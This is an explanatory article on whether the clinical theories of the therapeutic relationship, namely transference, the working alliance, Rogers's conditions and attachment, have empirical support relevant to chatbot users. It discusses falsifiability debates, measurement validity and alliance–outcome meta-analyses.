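# Which clinical theories of the therapeutic relationship have empirical support relevant to chatbots

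## What do the main theories of the therapeutic relationship say?

The therapeutic relationship is the relationship between a psychotherapist and a client. Clinicians have written about it since the 1890s, and researchers have measured parts of it since the mid-twentieth century. Several theories describe it, each with its own vocabulary, and people who write about artificial intelligence now use that vocabulary to describe relationships between users and chatbots.

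Writing about chatbots often uses the terms "transference" and "attachment" loosely. *Shrinkbots, Part II*, in Spike Art Magazine, states confidently that people have transference with their chatbots, and explains this as "projecting all kinds of attachments onto these nonhuman others". In QOSHE's *More Us Than It* (2026), a psychiatrist calls large language models, the software behind current chatbots, "more transference than machine". The two terms come from different research traditions. The study of transference began with what adult patients said and did in the consulting room, and the study of attachment began with small children separated from their parents. When someone claims that a user has "transference to" or "an attachment to" a chatbot, readers need to know which body of research the claim relies on, because findings from one do not carry over to the other.

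### Transference and countertransference

Transference means carrying feelings and expectations from earlier important relationships into a present one, such as the relationship with a therapist. The idea comes from Freud, the founder of psychoanalysis. In an essay first published in 1912 and included in *Collected Papers*, Freud (1924) argued that everyone forms a kind of template for loving in childhood and repeats it in later relationships. The patient fits the physician into a series of figures already in mind, often the father but sometimes the mother or a brother. The resulting feelings count as transference when they go beyond what the physician's conduct would justify. Freud wrote in 1914 that a patient may not remember defying his parents, yet defy the physician in the same way.

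Greenson describes a more ordinary case in *The Theory of Psychoanalytic Technique*. A thirty-five-year-old patient became tearful and angry when he kept her waiting two or three minutes, and imagined that he was giving the time to a favourite patient. Her associations led back to when she was five and would lie waiting for her father to kiss her good night, and he always went to her younger sister first.

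Freud saw transference as both an obstacle and a help. He thought that hostile and repressed erotic feelings obstruct the treatment, but he called conscious, friendly trust "unobjectionable" and credited it with the success of psychoanalysis and every other treatment. He warned that transference alone can often remove symptoms, but only for as long as the transference lasts. Applied to a chatbot, this would predict relief that ends when the user's trust in the program does. Freud did not think that analysis created transference, since he saw its crudest forms in institutions that did not practise analysis. His account therefore allows for transference outside the consulting room, although he had in mind only transference to other people.

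Freud introduced the term "countertransference" in 1910 for feelings that arise in the physician through the patient's influence on his unconscious, and he wanted analysts to recognise and overcome them. For instance, a therapist who once nursed a sick parent may find herself letting sessions with a frail client run over. Countertransference requires a therapist with feelings and a past, so it has no obvious counterpart in a chatbot. The psychiatrist in the QOSHE column applies the term to chatbot users instead, and recommends "countertransference awareness" to them.

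### The working alliance

The working alliance is the collaboration between client and therapist, made up of agreement on goals, agreement on tasks, and an emotional bond. The idea came from psychoanalysts who wanted a name for the part of the relationship that was not transference. *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy* (Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, 2018) credits the analyst Elizabeth Zetzel with coining "therapeutic alliance" in 1956 to describe the client's ability to use the healthy part of the ego to work with the analyst. Greenson described the alliance as a reasonable rapport that lets the patient work purposefully despite transference. For example, a patient may be furious with the analyst because of transference, but the alliance helps them still arrive on time and say what comes to mind.

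Most researchers now use "working alliance" and "therapeutic alliance" interchangeably. Flückiger and colleagues report that Greenson distinguished between the two, but Greenson treats them as the same thing in his own chapter.

The psychologist Edward Bordin extended the concept beyond psychoanalysis in *The Generalizability of the Psychoanalytic Concept of the Working Alliance* (1979). He proposed the three parts still used to define it: goal, task and bond. For example, a man who is afraid of driving might agree with his therapist that he wants to drive to work by spring (the goal) and that he will practise short routes and keep a record (the task), and he might trust her enough to admit to the days he stayed at home (the bond).

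Bordin claimed that every therapy contains such an alliance, that different therapies require different kinds, and that the strength of the alliance affects the result more than its kind does. He acknowledged that the direct evidence in 1979 was slight and came entirely from psychoanalytic treatment. Ardito and Rabellino (2011), in *Therapeutic Alliance and Outcome of Psychotherapy*, point out that in his account the alliance enables the patient to accept and follow a treatment but does not heal by itself. If that is right, a warm alliance with a program that offers no effective treatment should do little for symptoms.

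Researchers have since applied the idea to software. They call the alliance that a user reports with an app or chatbot a "digital therapeutic alliance" and usually measure it with questionnaires adapted from psychotherapy.

### Rogers's conditions and the real relationship

Carl Rogers, the American psychologist who founded client-centred therapy, emphasised three attitudes in the therapist: empathy, unconditional positive regard, and genuineness, which he called congruence. Suppose a student tells a counsellor that she has failed an exam and lied to her parents about it. A counsellor with these attitudes understands how trapped she feels, thinks no less of her for the lie, and does not pretend to be calm if he isn't.

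Besides the therapist's three attitudes, Rogers (1959), in *The Theory of Psychotherapy*, required that two persons be in contact, that the client be vulnerable or anxious, and that the client perceive the therapist's regard and empathy at least minimally. He considered the full set of conditions both necessary and sufficient. Ardito and Rabellino report that later work found these conditions essential to client-centred therapy in particular, which is a much narrower result.

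A chatbot user who reports feeling understood provides evidence of their own perception. Rogers also required the therapist to actually experience regard and empathy, which a user questionnaire cannot establish.

The real relationship is the part of the therapeutic relationship that is genuine and based on seeing the other person accurately. Greenson's example is a young man named Kevin who, in his fifth year of analysis, criticized him, with some difficulty, for talking too much and tending to exaggerate. Greenson thought Kevin was right. The psychologist Charles Gelso later divided the real relationship into genuineness and realism. Gelso (2011) defines genuineness as the intent to avoid deception, including self-deception, and realism as perceiving the other person in ways that befit them.

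Anna Freud remarked to Greenson that the concept of transference needs the concept of a real relationship, because calling something a distortion makes sense only if there is a real relationship to distort. Greenson thought that all transference contains some reality and that all real relationships contain some transference. Meissner's *The concept of the therapeutic alliance* likewise holds that alliance, transference and real relation are intertwined but distinguishable. Kleinian analysts, according to Greenson, don't accept the distinction and regard everything that passes between patient and analyst as transference or countertransference. Under that definition, any user who talks to a chatbot has transference to it, so the term adds no information.

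### Attachment

The British psychiatrist John Bowlby trained as a psychoanalyst but based attachment theory on observations of young children separated from their parents and on studies of animal behaviour. He argued that infants have an inborn tendency to keep close to a protective adult. The psychologist Mary Ainsworth then watched how one-year-olds behaved when their mothers briefly left the room and came back, and found consistent differences between the children.

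This work produced two meanings of "attachment". An attachment bond is a tie to one particular figure. Someone with such a bond seeks closeness to the figure, turns to it in distress, uses it as a safe base for exploring, and is distressed by separation. A toddler in a playground shows all four behaviors when she keeps her father within reach, runs to him when she falls, goes off to the slide while glancing back at him, and cries when he walks out of sight. An attachment style is a person's general tendency in close relationships. Researchers usually score it on two dimensions, anxiety (worry about being abandoned or unloved) and avoidance (discomfort with closeness and depending on others). When a partner doesn't answer a message, someone high in anxiety may send four more, while someone high in avoidance may decide that the answer never mattered.

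A bond is always to someone in particular, whereas a style stays with a person from one relationship to the next. A survey showing that people with an anxious style use chatbots more would therefore not show whether any of them had formed a bond with the chatbot.

Bowlby applied his attachment theory to psychotherapy late in life. Ardito and Rabellino place him among the writers who thought a patient's attachment to the therapist differed in quality from one based on childhood experience, which also distinguishes it from transference. The "bond" in the working alliance is a third concept. Bordin wrote of "bonds of trust and attachment", but he used "attachment" in its ordinary sense, without requiring any of Bowlby's four signs. A client can like and trust a therapist, and score high on a bond scale, without ever thinking of turning to that therapist when frightened.

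If a woman opens a chatbot every night after quarrelling with her husband, her relationship with it could involve transference, an attachment bond, a working alliance, or any combination of these. It involves transference if she expects from the chatbot what she once expected from someone else. She has an attachment bond if she goes to this particular chatbot when distressed and would be upset to lose access to it. She has a working alliance with it if the two have settled on something to work on and a way of doing so.

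### Three kinds of chatbot

Therapy chatbots, such as Woebot and Wysa, give exercises from an established treatment to people who want help with a symptom. The treatment is often cognitive behavioural therapy, in which people learn to test and change habits of thought and action. Companion chatbots, such as Replika, play a friend or romantic partner. General assistants, such as ChatGPT, answer questions and carry out tasks, though some users also confide in them.

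Bordin's theory gives a reason to treat therapy chatbots and companion chatbots separately. He defined the working alliance as one between a person who seeks change and a person who offers to help bring it about. A therapy chatbot fits that description, but a companion often doesn't, because many of its users want company and have no treatment goal to agree on. Bordin allowed in a footnote that the idea might be stretched to other settings, such as a prison where staff and inmates agree to get through their time together with as little upset as possible. He also thought that the bond that develops when a therapist gives a patient a form for daily records differs in kind from the bond that develops when a therapist shares personal feelings, even if neither is stronger.

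The published evidence is divided in the same way. *Does the Digital Therapeutic Alliance Exist?*, by Malouin-Lachance, Capolupo and colleagues, reviewed 28 studies, 12 of them on AI-powered chatbots. It included only psychotherapeutic interventions and excluded 499 articles that lacked one, so its conclusions don't cover companions or general assistants. People who sign up for a course of exercises for low mood also differ from people who choose a companion for closeness, so a rate of dependence found among companion users would be a poor guide to the rate among people doing the exercises. Designs vary even within one kind of chatbot. One of the reviewed studies found that rule-based programs, which choose from prewritten replies, limited the bond that users formed.

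### How researchers report effects

Most of the evidence on these theories is correlational. A correlation, written r, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. Squaring r gives the variance explained, which is the share of the variation in one quantity that the other accounts for statistically. A correlation of .30 explains 9% of the variance, but this doesn't show that one quantity causes the other.

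In one study reviewed by Malouin-Lachance and colleagues, chatbot users scored higher on alliance than people who read self-help material, with a standardised difference (d) of 0.83. This is the gap between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, the typical spread of individual scores. If scores follow a bell curve, the average chatbot user scored higher than about 80% of the readers.

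The two measures convert into each other. For two groups of equal size,

d = 2r / √(1 − r²),

so the correlation of .278 that Flückiger and colleagues report between alliance and outcome equals a d of .579. It also equals about 8% of the variance. The same finding can sound large or small depending on which figure a writer picks.

A standardised coefficient, beta, comes from a model with several predictors. It is the expected change in the outcome, in standard deviations, when one predictor rises by one standard deviation and the others stay the same. Its size depends on which other predictors are in the model, so betas from different studies are hard to compare.

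A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one estimate, giving more weight to the more precise ones. It also shows how much the studies disagree. It cannot correct a flaw that all the studies share, so pooling correlational studies does not establish that one thing causes another.

In a randomised trial, researchers assign treatments by chance, so the groups differ at the outset only by luck and a later difference is good evidence that the treatment caused it. That evidence covers only what the researchers randomised. If people assigned to a chatbot improve more than people on a waiting list, the chatbot helped, but the researchers did not randomise the quality of the alliance people formed with it, so the trial alone does not show that the alliance caused the improvement.

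Researchers who cannot randomise a relationship often follow it over time and separate two kinds of effect. A between-person effect is a difference between people, for example that clients with better alliances end treatment with fewer symptoms. A within-person effect is a change in one person over time, for example that a client has fewer symptoms than usual after a better session than usual. The two effects can point in opposite directions, as when people who take many painkillers are in more pain than people who take few, yet each of them hurts less after a tablet. Within-person results come closer to showing cause because stable traits such as personality or childhood history cannot explain them, though a good week at work might still improve both the session and the client's mood.

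A moderator changes the size of an effect. Attachment anxiety would be a moderator if a companion chatbot eased loneliness in people with low attachment anxiety but deepened it in those with high attachment anxiety. A mediator is a step through which an effect comes about. Malouin-Lachance and colleagues describe a study in which alliance predicted fewer symptoms through people's growing confidence that they could manage their emotions. To support a claim of mediation, researchers have to measure the steps in the right order and rule out a common cause.

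## When is a clinical theory testable, and when is it only an interpretation?

A clinical theory is testable if someone can say in advance which observations would count against it. An interpretation makes sense of events that have already happened, and it may fit them well without ruling anything out. Philosophers have argued for decades over whether psychoanalysis offers testable theories or only interpretations. Their arguments bear directly on transference, but they can also be used to judge the other theories of the therapeutic relationship.

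### Popper's charge

In the lecture *Science*, the philosopher Karl Popper (1957) recalled that his friends in Vienna in 1919 admired Freud and the psychiatrist Alfred Adler because their theories seemed to explain everything. Popper once described a child's case to Adler, who immediately attributed it to feelings of inferiority, although he had never seen the child. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his "thousandfold experience". Popper concluded that the earlier cases had shown only that Adler could interpret them in terms of his theory.

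Popper held that a good theory forbids certain things to happen. Einstein's theory predicted that stars near the sun would look slightly out of place during an eclipse, and photographs showing no shift would have refuted the theory. By contrast, Popper could think of no human behaviour that a Freudian would be unable to explain. In his best-known example, one man pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another dies trying to save the child. A Freudian can say that the first man suffers from repression and that the second has achieved sublimation, the redirection of an unacceptable impulse towards something worthwhile. Popper did not think Freud's ideas worthless, and he thought some of them might one day belong to a testable psychology.

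The claim that every user has transference to a chatbot has the same problem. Devotion can be interpreted as positive transference, irritation as negative transference, and indifference as a defence against both.

Von Eckardt (1983), in *Adolf Grünbaum*, describes how other philosophers debated whether Freud's theory is testable. Ernest Nagel argued in 1959 that a testable theory needs consequences that people can work out before they see the data, and that at least some of its terms must have fixed links to things people can observe. He found Freud's wording too loose on both counts. Wesley Salmon and John Hospers disagreed, though they granted that a man's unconscious hostility to his father could show itself in many ways, so no single act would refute the hypothesis. Hospers thought the list of possible signs was finite, and that if the man showed none of them, the hypothesis would be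 false. This defence works only if the analyst lists the signs before looking at the data.

### Grünbaum's reply

Adolf Grünbaum, a philosopher of physics who turned to psychoanalysis in the 1970s, thought that Popper had misidentified the fault in psychoanalysis. As Von Eckardt reports, he objected that Popper had made up the drowning example instead of taking one from Freud. Both kinds of act in the example do occur, so a good psychology ought to explain both, and a Freudian can explain them so easily only by assuming whatever is convenient about each man's past. Freud had also stated in 1895 what finding would refute his account of anxiety neurosis, and in 1897 he gave up his hypothesis that childhood seduction causes hysteria. In a 1994 exchange in The New York Review of Books, Grünbaum gave an example of a Freudian claim he considered false, and therefore testable. Freud had held that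 nobody develops paranoid delusions without repressed homosexuality, yet some openly gay people have such delusions.

Grünbaum argued that Freud's evidence could not support Freud's causal claims. In *The Hermeneutic Versus the Scientific Conception of Psychoanalysis*, Grünbaum (2012) explains that to show that X makes a difference to Y, researchers must compare how often Y occurs with and without X. Suppose a hundred people with colds drink coffee every day for two weeks and recover. Nobody can credit the coffee without knowing how many people recover without drinking it. An analyst who sees only patients in analysis cannot make this comparison.

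Suggestion adds to the problem, because a patient may pick up what the analyst expects to hear and then say it, so apparent evidence for the analyst's theory may have come from the analyst. In another letter to The New York Review of Books, Grünbaum cited the analyst Judd Marmor, who had found that the therapist's influence heavily contaminates patients' supposedly free associations. A patient's recovery doesn't show that the theory is right either, because the expectation of getting better might have produced it.

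Grünbaum argues that even uncontaminated records would be inadequate, because a resemblance between two events does not show that one caused the other. He sees houses every day, so if he dreams of a house, he cannot attribute the dream to having seen one the day before. He contrasts this with an imaginary woman who has never heard of Frank Lloyd Wright's house Fallingwater, visits it, and that night dreams of it in detail for the first time. Her visit plausibly affected what she dreamed. Transference interpretations look more like the first dream. A patient may treat the analyst as he once treated his father, but the likeness does not show that what happened with his father made him ill. A therapist's report that a client treats a chatbot like a parent has the same weakness if the therapist uses it to explain the client's distress.

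### Replies from defenders of psychoanalysis

Karl Jaspers, Paul Ricoeur and Jürgen Habermas answered that psychoanalysis uncovers meanings, much as a reader does with a text, and does not look for causes. They held that Freud had misunderstood his own work. Grünbaum replied that "meaning" here implies a causal claim. When a paediatrician says that a child's spots "mean measles", she is naming their cause, and Freud spoke of symptoms in the same way. This reply is persuasive when the question is about harm. The claim that transference to a chatbot makes users lonelier is causal, even if it is called an interpretation.

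In The New York Review of Books, the philosopher Thomas Nagel agreed that psychoanalytic hypotheses are causal and need evidence, but he thought the best evidence was close understanding of individual people. He argued that everyone explains behaviour by beliefs and wishes, that daily life constantly confirms that this works, and that Freud extended the method to wishes people do not know they have. His example was an elderly man with mixed feelings about his inherited wealth, who fell asleep whenever stock market reports came on the radio. After a psychiatrist suggested that the sleepiness expressed difficult feelings about his father, the man remembered his father telling him, over fifty years earlier, to listen to such reports.

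Grünbaum suspected that the man was bored, and that the psychiatrist's remark had shaped what came next. Nagel complained that Grünbaum used suggestion as an "all-purpose alternative explanation". Nagel had a point, since a critic who can always appeal to suggestion is also hard to refute. But Grünbaum asked whose intuition should settle the matter when Freudians and later schools explain the same patient differently. Nagel conceded that he could not judge between the later schools.

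Howard Shevrin, a psychoanalyst and experimenter, agreed that independent evidence was needed. His team had analysts choose words that they linked to the unconscious causes of a patient's phobia, then showed the patient those words both below and above the threshold of awareness. Shevrin reported that the words could be grouped together from the patient's brain responses only when the patient was unaware of them. This was a real test because the responses might not have shown that pattern. The result supports the idea that people process such words unconsciously, but it does not show that the supposed causes produced the phobia.

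Freud sometimes attributed criticism of psychoanalysis to the critics' own repressions. This traditional defence deserves no weight. Even Robinson (1993), who sets out to defend Freud against Grünbaum and others in *Freud and his Critics*, calls this kind of argument "entirely out of bounds".

### Constructs and the questionnaires that measure them

Grünbaum (2012), in *A century of psychoanalysis*, quotes a warning from Paul Meehl, a psychologist and psychoanalyst. Meehl wrote that unless analysts remedied these problems, people would go on accepting or rejecting psychoanalysis "mostly as a matter of personal taste". Decades earlier, he had helped work out how psychologists can test claims about things nobody observes directly.

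A construct is an attribute that researchers infer from what people say and do, such as anxiety or the strength of an alliance. Construct validity is how well a test measures the construct it is meant to measure. Cronbach and Meehl developed the idea in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), after serving on a committee of the American Psychological Association. Edward Bordin, who later wrote the three-part definition of the working alliance, was also a member of that committee.

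Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test whose scores correlate .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. The test may measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. Further studies find that the scores also correlate .45 with friends' ratings of tenseness and .68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. This makes the anxiety interpretation much more plausible, because a measure of ambition should correlate with career aims. Cronbach and Meehl call the laws that connect a construct to other constructs and to observations its nomological network. If predictions from that network keep failing, researchers can no longer claim that the test measures the construct.

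Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice on validating measures, and that the validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown.

Psychologists use the term "jingle fallacy" for the assumption that two scales measure the same thing because they have the same name. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of two researchers who study "aggressiveness". One means open assault and the other includes repressed hostility, so evidence that convinces the second that a test is valid will convince the first that it is not. They also describe tests of "empathy" in which people predicted a stranger's answers to a questionnaire. A mathematical analysis showed that the scores depended partly on how test-takers saw people in general, so a high score was no evidence of insight into that particular stranger. With chatbots, one "attachment"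 scale might measure how much users enjoy the conversations and another whether they turn to the chatbot when frightened, so results from the first would be weak evidence about the second.

Even a single questionnaire may change its meaning between settings. Measurement invariance is the property that a questionnaire measures the same thing in two groups or settings, so that researchers can compare its scores. Statisticians often model a person's answer to one item as

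x = τ + λη + e,

where η is the strength of the construct, λ is how far the answer rises with each extra unit of it, τ is the expected answer when η is zero, and e is random error. Researchers first check that the items group together in the same way in both settings. If λ is also equal for each item, they can compare how the construct relates to other things, such as symptoms. To compare averages, they need equal τ as well.

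An item might ask whether the other party likes the client. If many users doubt that software can like anyone, τ might be 2 with a human therapist but 1 with a chatbot, even if λ is 0.5 in both settings. Clients with an equal bond of 4 would then answer 4 about the therapist and 3 about the chatbot, and a researcher who ignored the difference in τ would wrongly report a weaker bond with the chatbot. The researcher could also overestimate the bond with the chatbot if people overrate it out of politeness or expect less of it.

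### Five questions for every construct

Five questions follow from these arguments, and they apply equally to transference, the working alliance, attachment, empathy and the real relationship.

1. Can researchers measure it reliably? Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that is not random error. If a scale has a reliability of .50 and the outcome measure one of .80, random error will shrink a true correlation of .50 to about .32, since .50 × √(.50 × .80) ≈ .32. Where the measure is a clinician's judgement, different clinicians also have to agree. In 1956 eight senior analysts in Chicago began interpreting the same case material independently and then tried to reach agreement. They gave up after three years.
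2. Does it predict outcomes in therapy? A construct that fails to predict how clients fare with human therapists gives little reason to expect that it will predict how users fare with chatbots.
3. Is there causal evidence? Grünbaum's comparison of cases with and without X applies here, and randomised trials and within-person studies come closest to providing it.
4. Does the measure keep its meaning with a chatbot? Invariance is one part of the answer. Researchers also have to check that the scores still predict what they predict in therapy.
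5. Does it imply a claim about harm that could fail? The claim has to name a harm, a group of users and a comparison, so that a study could find no difference.

### An example: the withdrawn model

Researchers have begun to study how users react when companies withdraw chatbot models and replace them with new ones. An invented case shows how the theories differ. A woman has talked to the same general-purpose assistant most evenings for a year, partly about her work and partly about her divorce. When the company withdraws the model, she cries, sleeps badly for two weeks, and tells a friend that it "left without saying goodbye".

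All four of the following readings fit these facts. They differ in what they predict about other users and about what will help.

| Reading | Which users should be most distressed | What should bring relief |
|---|---|---|
| Transference | Those for whom the withdrawal repeats a painful event in an important earlier relationship | Working through that relationship, or a new figure who fits the same pattern |
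| Working alliance | Those in the middle of work on an agreed goal | A replacement that takes up the same goals and tasks |
| Attachment bond | Those who already turned to this model in distress and felt safer for it | The return of the same model, or comfort from another attachment figure |
| Loss of a valued service | Those who relied on it most and find it hardest to replace | Any replacement that works as well and keeps their records |

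A user's distress when a model is withdrawn cannot itself be evidence of an attachment bond, because the bond is supposed to explain the distress. Researchers would need data from before the withdrawal on whether she turned to the model when she was frightened, and whether having it available made her bolder elsewhere. If users with those signs are no more upset than equally heavy users without them, that counts against the attachment interpretation. A high score for anxious attachment style would not be enough to support it, since someone anxious about relationships in general may react badly to many kinds of loss.

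A good replacement helps to distinguish the other explanations. Suppose the company gives her a new model that does the same work equally well and has all her old conversations. If she feels better within days, she had probably lost a service or a working partner. If she finds the new model just as useful but still misses the old one a month later, a bond becomes more likely. To tell a working partner from a service, researchers could compare people who were working with the model toward a personal goal with people who used it just as much for recipes and spreadsheets. They would have to analyze the goal and task parts of the alliance separately from the bond part, which might predict distress for the same reasons attachment does.

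Transference is the hardest to test. Her remark about not saying goodbye invites the question of who else left her, and there will almost certainly be someone, because nearly everybody has lost or been disappointed by a person who mattered. Abandonment will therefore fit most users' histories, much as Grünbaum's dream of a house fits any day on which he has seen one. A fairer test would record many users' accounts of their early relationships before the withdrawal, then have raters try to match the accounts to the users' reactions without knowing whose were whose. If the raters did no better than chance, the transference reading would have failed that test. If they did better, the test would show that the reactions resemble the early relationships, but not that those relationships caused them.

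More than one interpretation may be true of her, but her two bad weeks don't prove that the chatbot harmed her, because people also grieve for friends who did them good. A testable claim about harm might be that three months after a chatbot is withdrawn, users who had shown signs of a bond with it see their friends less often than equally heavy users who had not. A study could contradict this claim by finding that both groups see their friends equally often.

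### What interpretation is still good for

Clinicians who listen closely to one person often supply ideas for researchers to test. Cronbach and Meehl accepted that a new construct starts out vague, with few connections to anything observable, and becomes more definite as research proceeds. A therapist who notices that several clients speak of a chatbot that has been withdrawn as they speak of a parent has found something worth studying.

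An interpretation can also help the person it concerns. Caws, in *Psychoanalysis as the Idiosyncratic Science of the Individual Subject*, defends psychoanalysis as a set of local theories, each worked out for a single patient, rather than a general science of the mind. On this view, the woman's therapist might ask whether the withdrawal reminds her of her husband's leaving. She may recognise the pattern, or she may say it was nothing like that and she misses having somebody to talk to at eleven at night. Either answer could help them decide what to do next, but a regulator couldn't learn from it how many other users had reacted the same way, or whether the company should have kept the model running.

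## Does a good working alliance cause better results in psychotherapy?

Clients who rate their working alliance highly tend to end psychotherapy with fewer symptoms than clients who rate it poorly. Researchers have found this link in hundreds of studies. Hardly anyone disputes it, but researchers disagree about what causes it. A good alliance may help clients recover, but clients who are already recovering may also rate the alliance more highly, and some clients may be more likely than others both to get on with a therapist and to recover.

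### How researchers measure the alliance

The Working Alliance Inventory (WAI), which Adam Horvath and Leslie Greenberg published in 1989, has a scale for each of the three parts of Bordin's definition. Clients rate 36 statements in the original version and 12 in the short form, the WAI-SR. A typical bond item is "My therapist and I respect each other". In the short form, the goal items cover whether client and therapist agree on what is important for the client to work on, and the task items cover whether the client believes that the work they are doing will help. There are also versions for therapists and observers.

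A client can score high on one part of the alliance and low on another. Flückiger and colleagues include an exchange from the fifth session of cognitive behavioural therapy with a man who had generalised anxiety. He trusts the therapist as an expert to show him the best way forward, but he calls the thought diary they had agreed on "damned silly stuff". When the therapist asks whether he means the diary or the thoughts in it, he turns out to be afraid of looking honestly at the wilder person he was before he married. He also isn't sure whether to discuss the diary with his wife. At the start of the session he would probably have scored well on bond and poorly on task. The agreement Bordin described often has to be negotiated, and a client who simply does as he is told has not reached it.

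The WAI is one of 39 alliance measures that Flückiger and colleagues counted in the studies they combined in 2018. Clients answer the items within each of the four best-known measures consistently (reliability coefficients of .81 to .87), but the four share less than half their variance with one another. Their correlations are therefore below about .71, which is low for questionnaires meant to measure the same thing. The meaning of a single item may also change during treatment. A client can easily agree with "I feel that my therapist appreciates me" in a friendly second session, but agreeing means more after the two have been through something painful.

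Despite these differences, the measures predict recovery about equally well. The correlation with outcome was .24 for the WAI, .22 for the California Psychotherapy Alliance Scale and .26 for the Helping Alliance Questionnaire, and these differences were small enough to be due to chance. All three seem to measure a general sense of working together with confidence.

### How well the alliance predicts outcome

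The 2018 meta-analysis covered 295 independent samples and more than 30,000 patients, from studies published over four decades. The correlation between alliance and outcome was .278, which means alliance accounted for about 8% of the variance in outcomes. The 95% confidence interval, which shows how far chance could have shifted the estimate, ran from .256 to .299, or roughly 7% to 9%. *How important is the therapeutic relationship?* (Kaiser, 2025) translates the correlation into a 59% chance that a client with an above-average alliance has an above-average outcome, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

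Bordin claimed that the alliance matters in every kind of therapy, and the evidence supports this part of his theory well. The correlation between alliance and outcome ranged from .20 in cognitive behavioural therapy to .28 in interpersonal therapy, and the differences between treatments were not statistically significant. The correlation was weaker among people with substance use disorders (.14) and eating disorders (.15). Results also varied between studies more than chance would explain, although only 2% of the samples showed a negative correlation.

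For therapy by internet, email, video or telephone, Flückiger and colleagues (2018) found almost the same correlation, .275, or about 7.6% of the variance, in 23 samples with 1,178 clients. Larger meta-analyses have since found lower correlations. *The association between quality of therapeutic alliance and treatment outcomes in teletherapy* (2024) reported .15, or about 2% of the variance, for therapy by video or telephone, in 34 samples with 4,862 people. *Alliance in internet-based interventions* (2026) reported .21, or about 4%, in 40 samples with 2,864 people. The alliance predicts outcome when client and therapist are not in the same room, but probably less well than the 2018 figure suggested.

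### Why the correlation could mislead

An alliance score can predict a patient's outcome without contributing to it. Suppose a woman's panic attacks stop in the third week of treatment, for whatever reason. In the fourth week she fills in the WAI and, because she feels grateful, rates her therapist highly. She is still well when treatment ends.

Studies that measure the alliance late in treatment are most open to this problem. Their correlation with outcome was .30, compared with .22 for studies that measured the alliance in the first five sessions. Some of that gap would appear anyway, because measurements taken close together usually correlate more strongly. The early figure is safer to rely on, and it corresponds to about 5% of the variance in outcomes.

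Researchers can also adjust for how ill clients were at the start and how much they had already improved. In 66 studies that reported the correlation between alliance and outcome with and without adjustment, adjusting lowered it only from .25 to .22. *Assessing the Alliance–Outcome Association Adjusted for Patient Characteristics and Treatment Processes* (Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, 2020) repeated the comparison with 60 samples and 6,061 people. Some studies adjusted for clients' characteristics at intake, some for things that happened during treatment, such as how competently the therapist delivered it, and some for both. The correlations stayed between .23 and .31 with or without adjustment. Early improvement and initial severity therefore cannot explain most of the link.

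But researchers can adjust only for what they have measured. Dunn, Emsley and Liu (2015), in *Evaluation and validation of social and psychological markers in randomised trials*, explain why this matters with a simple equation:

Y(1) = Y(0) + Δ

Here Y(1) is how a person fares with therapy, Y(0) is how the same person would have fared without it, and Δ is what therapy adds. Suppose people who would have recovered without therapy find it easier to get on with a therapist. Alliance will then correlate with Y(1) even if Δ is zero for everyone.

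Dunn and colleagues describe an example from medicine, an HIV vaccine trial in which vaccinated people with a strong immune response were less likely to become infected than those with a weak one. The vaccine showed no protection when the whole vaccinated group was compared with the unvaccinated group. The strong responders probably had better immunity before they were vaccinated, so a comparison among vaccinated people alone would have wrongly suggested that the vaccine worked.

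A client's readiness for therapy could play the same role as that immunity. *A multilevel meta-analysis of client and therapist predictors for alliance quality* (2025), which drew on 130 studies and 12,449 clients, found a correlation of .34 between readiness and later alliance. If readiness were the only thing linking alliance to outcome, the correlation between alliance and outcome would equal readiness's correlation with alliance multiplied by its correlation with outcome. To produce the early figure of .22, readiness would have to correlate .22 / .34 ≈ .65 with outcome. Hardly anything measured before therapy predicts outcome that well. Readiness alone therefore probably doesn't explain the correlation, though several such causes together might.

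The correlation also can't be due entirely to cheerful people rating both the alliance and the outcome highly. It was still .22 when observers rated the alliance, and also .22 when independent observers rated the outcome.

### Following clients from session to session

Within-person studies avoid many of these problems. Flückiger, Rubel and colleagues (2020), in *The reciprocal relationship between alliance and early treatment symptoms*, reanalysed 17 datasets from nine countries, with 5,350 patients, and looked at the first seven sessions. Patients typically rated their symptoms at the start of a session and the alliance at the end. The main model, slightly simplified, was

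S(t+1) = β₀ + β₁A(t) + β₂S(t) + e,

where A(t) is the alliance at session t, S(t) is the level of symptoms at that session, and e is error. Each score is the distance from the patient's own average, in units of the patient's own standard deviation. β₁ therefore shows whether a better session than usual comes before a better week than usual, after allowing for how the patient already felt.

β₁ was −.065, with a confidence interval from −.092 to −.038. The effect is in the expected direction and unlikely to be chance, but it is small. If a woman's score on a depression questionnaire typically varies by 4 points around her own average, a session one standard deviation better than usual would be followed by a score about a quarter of a point lower.

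The researchers also found that symptoms at the start of a session predicted the alliance at the end of it. The coefficient was −.148, more than twice as large as the one for the alliance predicting later symptoms. The researchers warn against interpreting this as a stronger effect, because the two coefficients cover different lengths of time. Symptoms had about 50 minutes to affect the alliance rating, whereas the alliance had about a week to affect symptoms, during which other events could also affect them. One team that measured the alliance before and after each session of therapy for panic disorder found that it rose during sessions and fell between them, so the timing of the questionnaire affects the rating.

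Alliance and symptoms therefore seem to affect each other, but the average effects hardly support the researchers' phrase "positive upward spiral", which suggests that gains build on one another. An alliance gain of one standard deviation lowers the next week's symptoms by .065, which in turn raises that week's alliance by .065 × .148, or about .01. A good session seems to help most when the patient's alliance is already good. The link from alliance to symptoms was about −.09 for patients whose alliance was generally one standard deviation better than average, and about −.04 for those one standard deviation below.

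Patients rated both their symptoms and the alliance in these datasets, so a passing mood could still affect both. Rilveria (2026), in *Whose alliance shapes whose appraisal?*, followed 54 clients in the Philippines and their therapists over eight to ten sessions and collected ratings from both. A person's own alliance rating mainly predicted how good that person thought the next session was, with weaker evidence that it predicted the severity of the client's condition. This suggests that people may like a session that does not reduce symptoms, although a study of 54 pairs could easily have missed an effect as small as −.065.

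### Stable and changing alliance

The psychologist Sigal Zilcha-Mano, who contributed to the 2020 session-by-session analysis, divides the alliance into a trait-like part and a state-like part. The trait-like part is the client's general ability to form good relationships, which would show with almost any therapist. The state-like part is the change in the alliance during a particular treatment. The alliance is an active ingredient of therapy only if the state-like part improves results. A correlation between people mixes the two parts, so the within-person figure of −.065 is better evidence about cause than the much larger .278.

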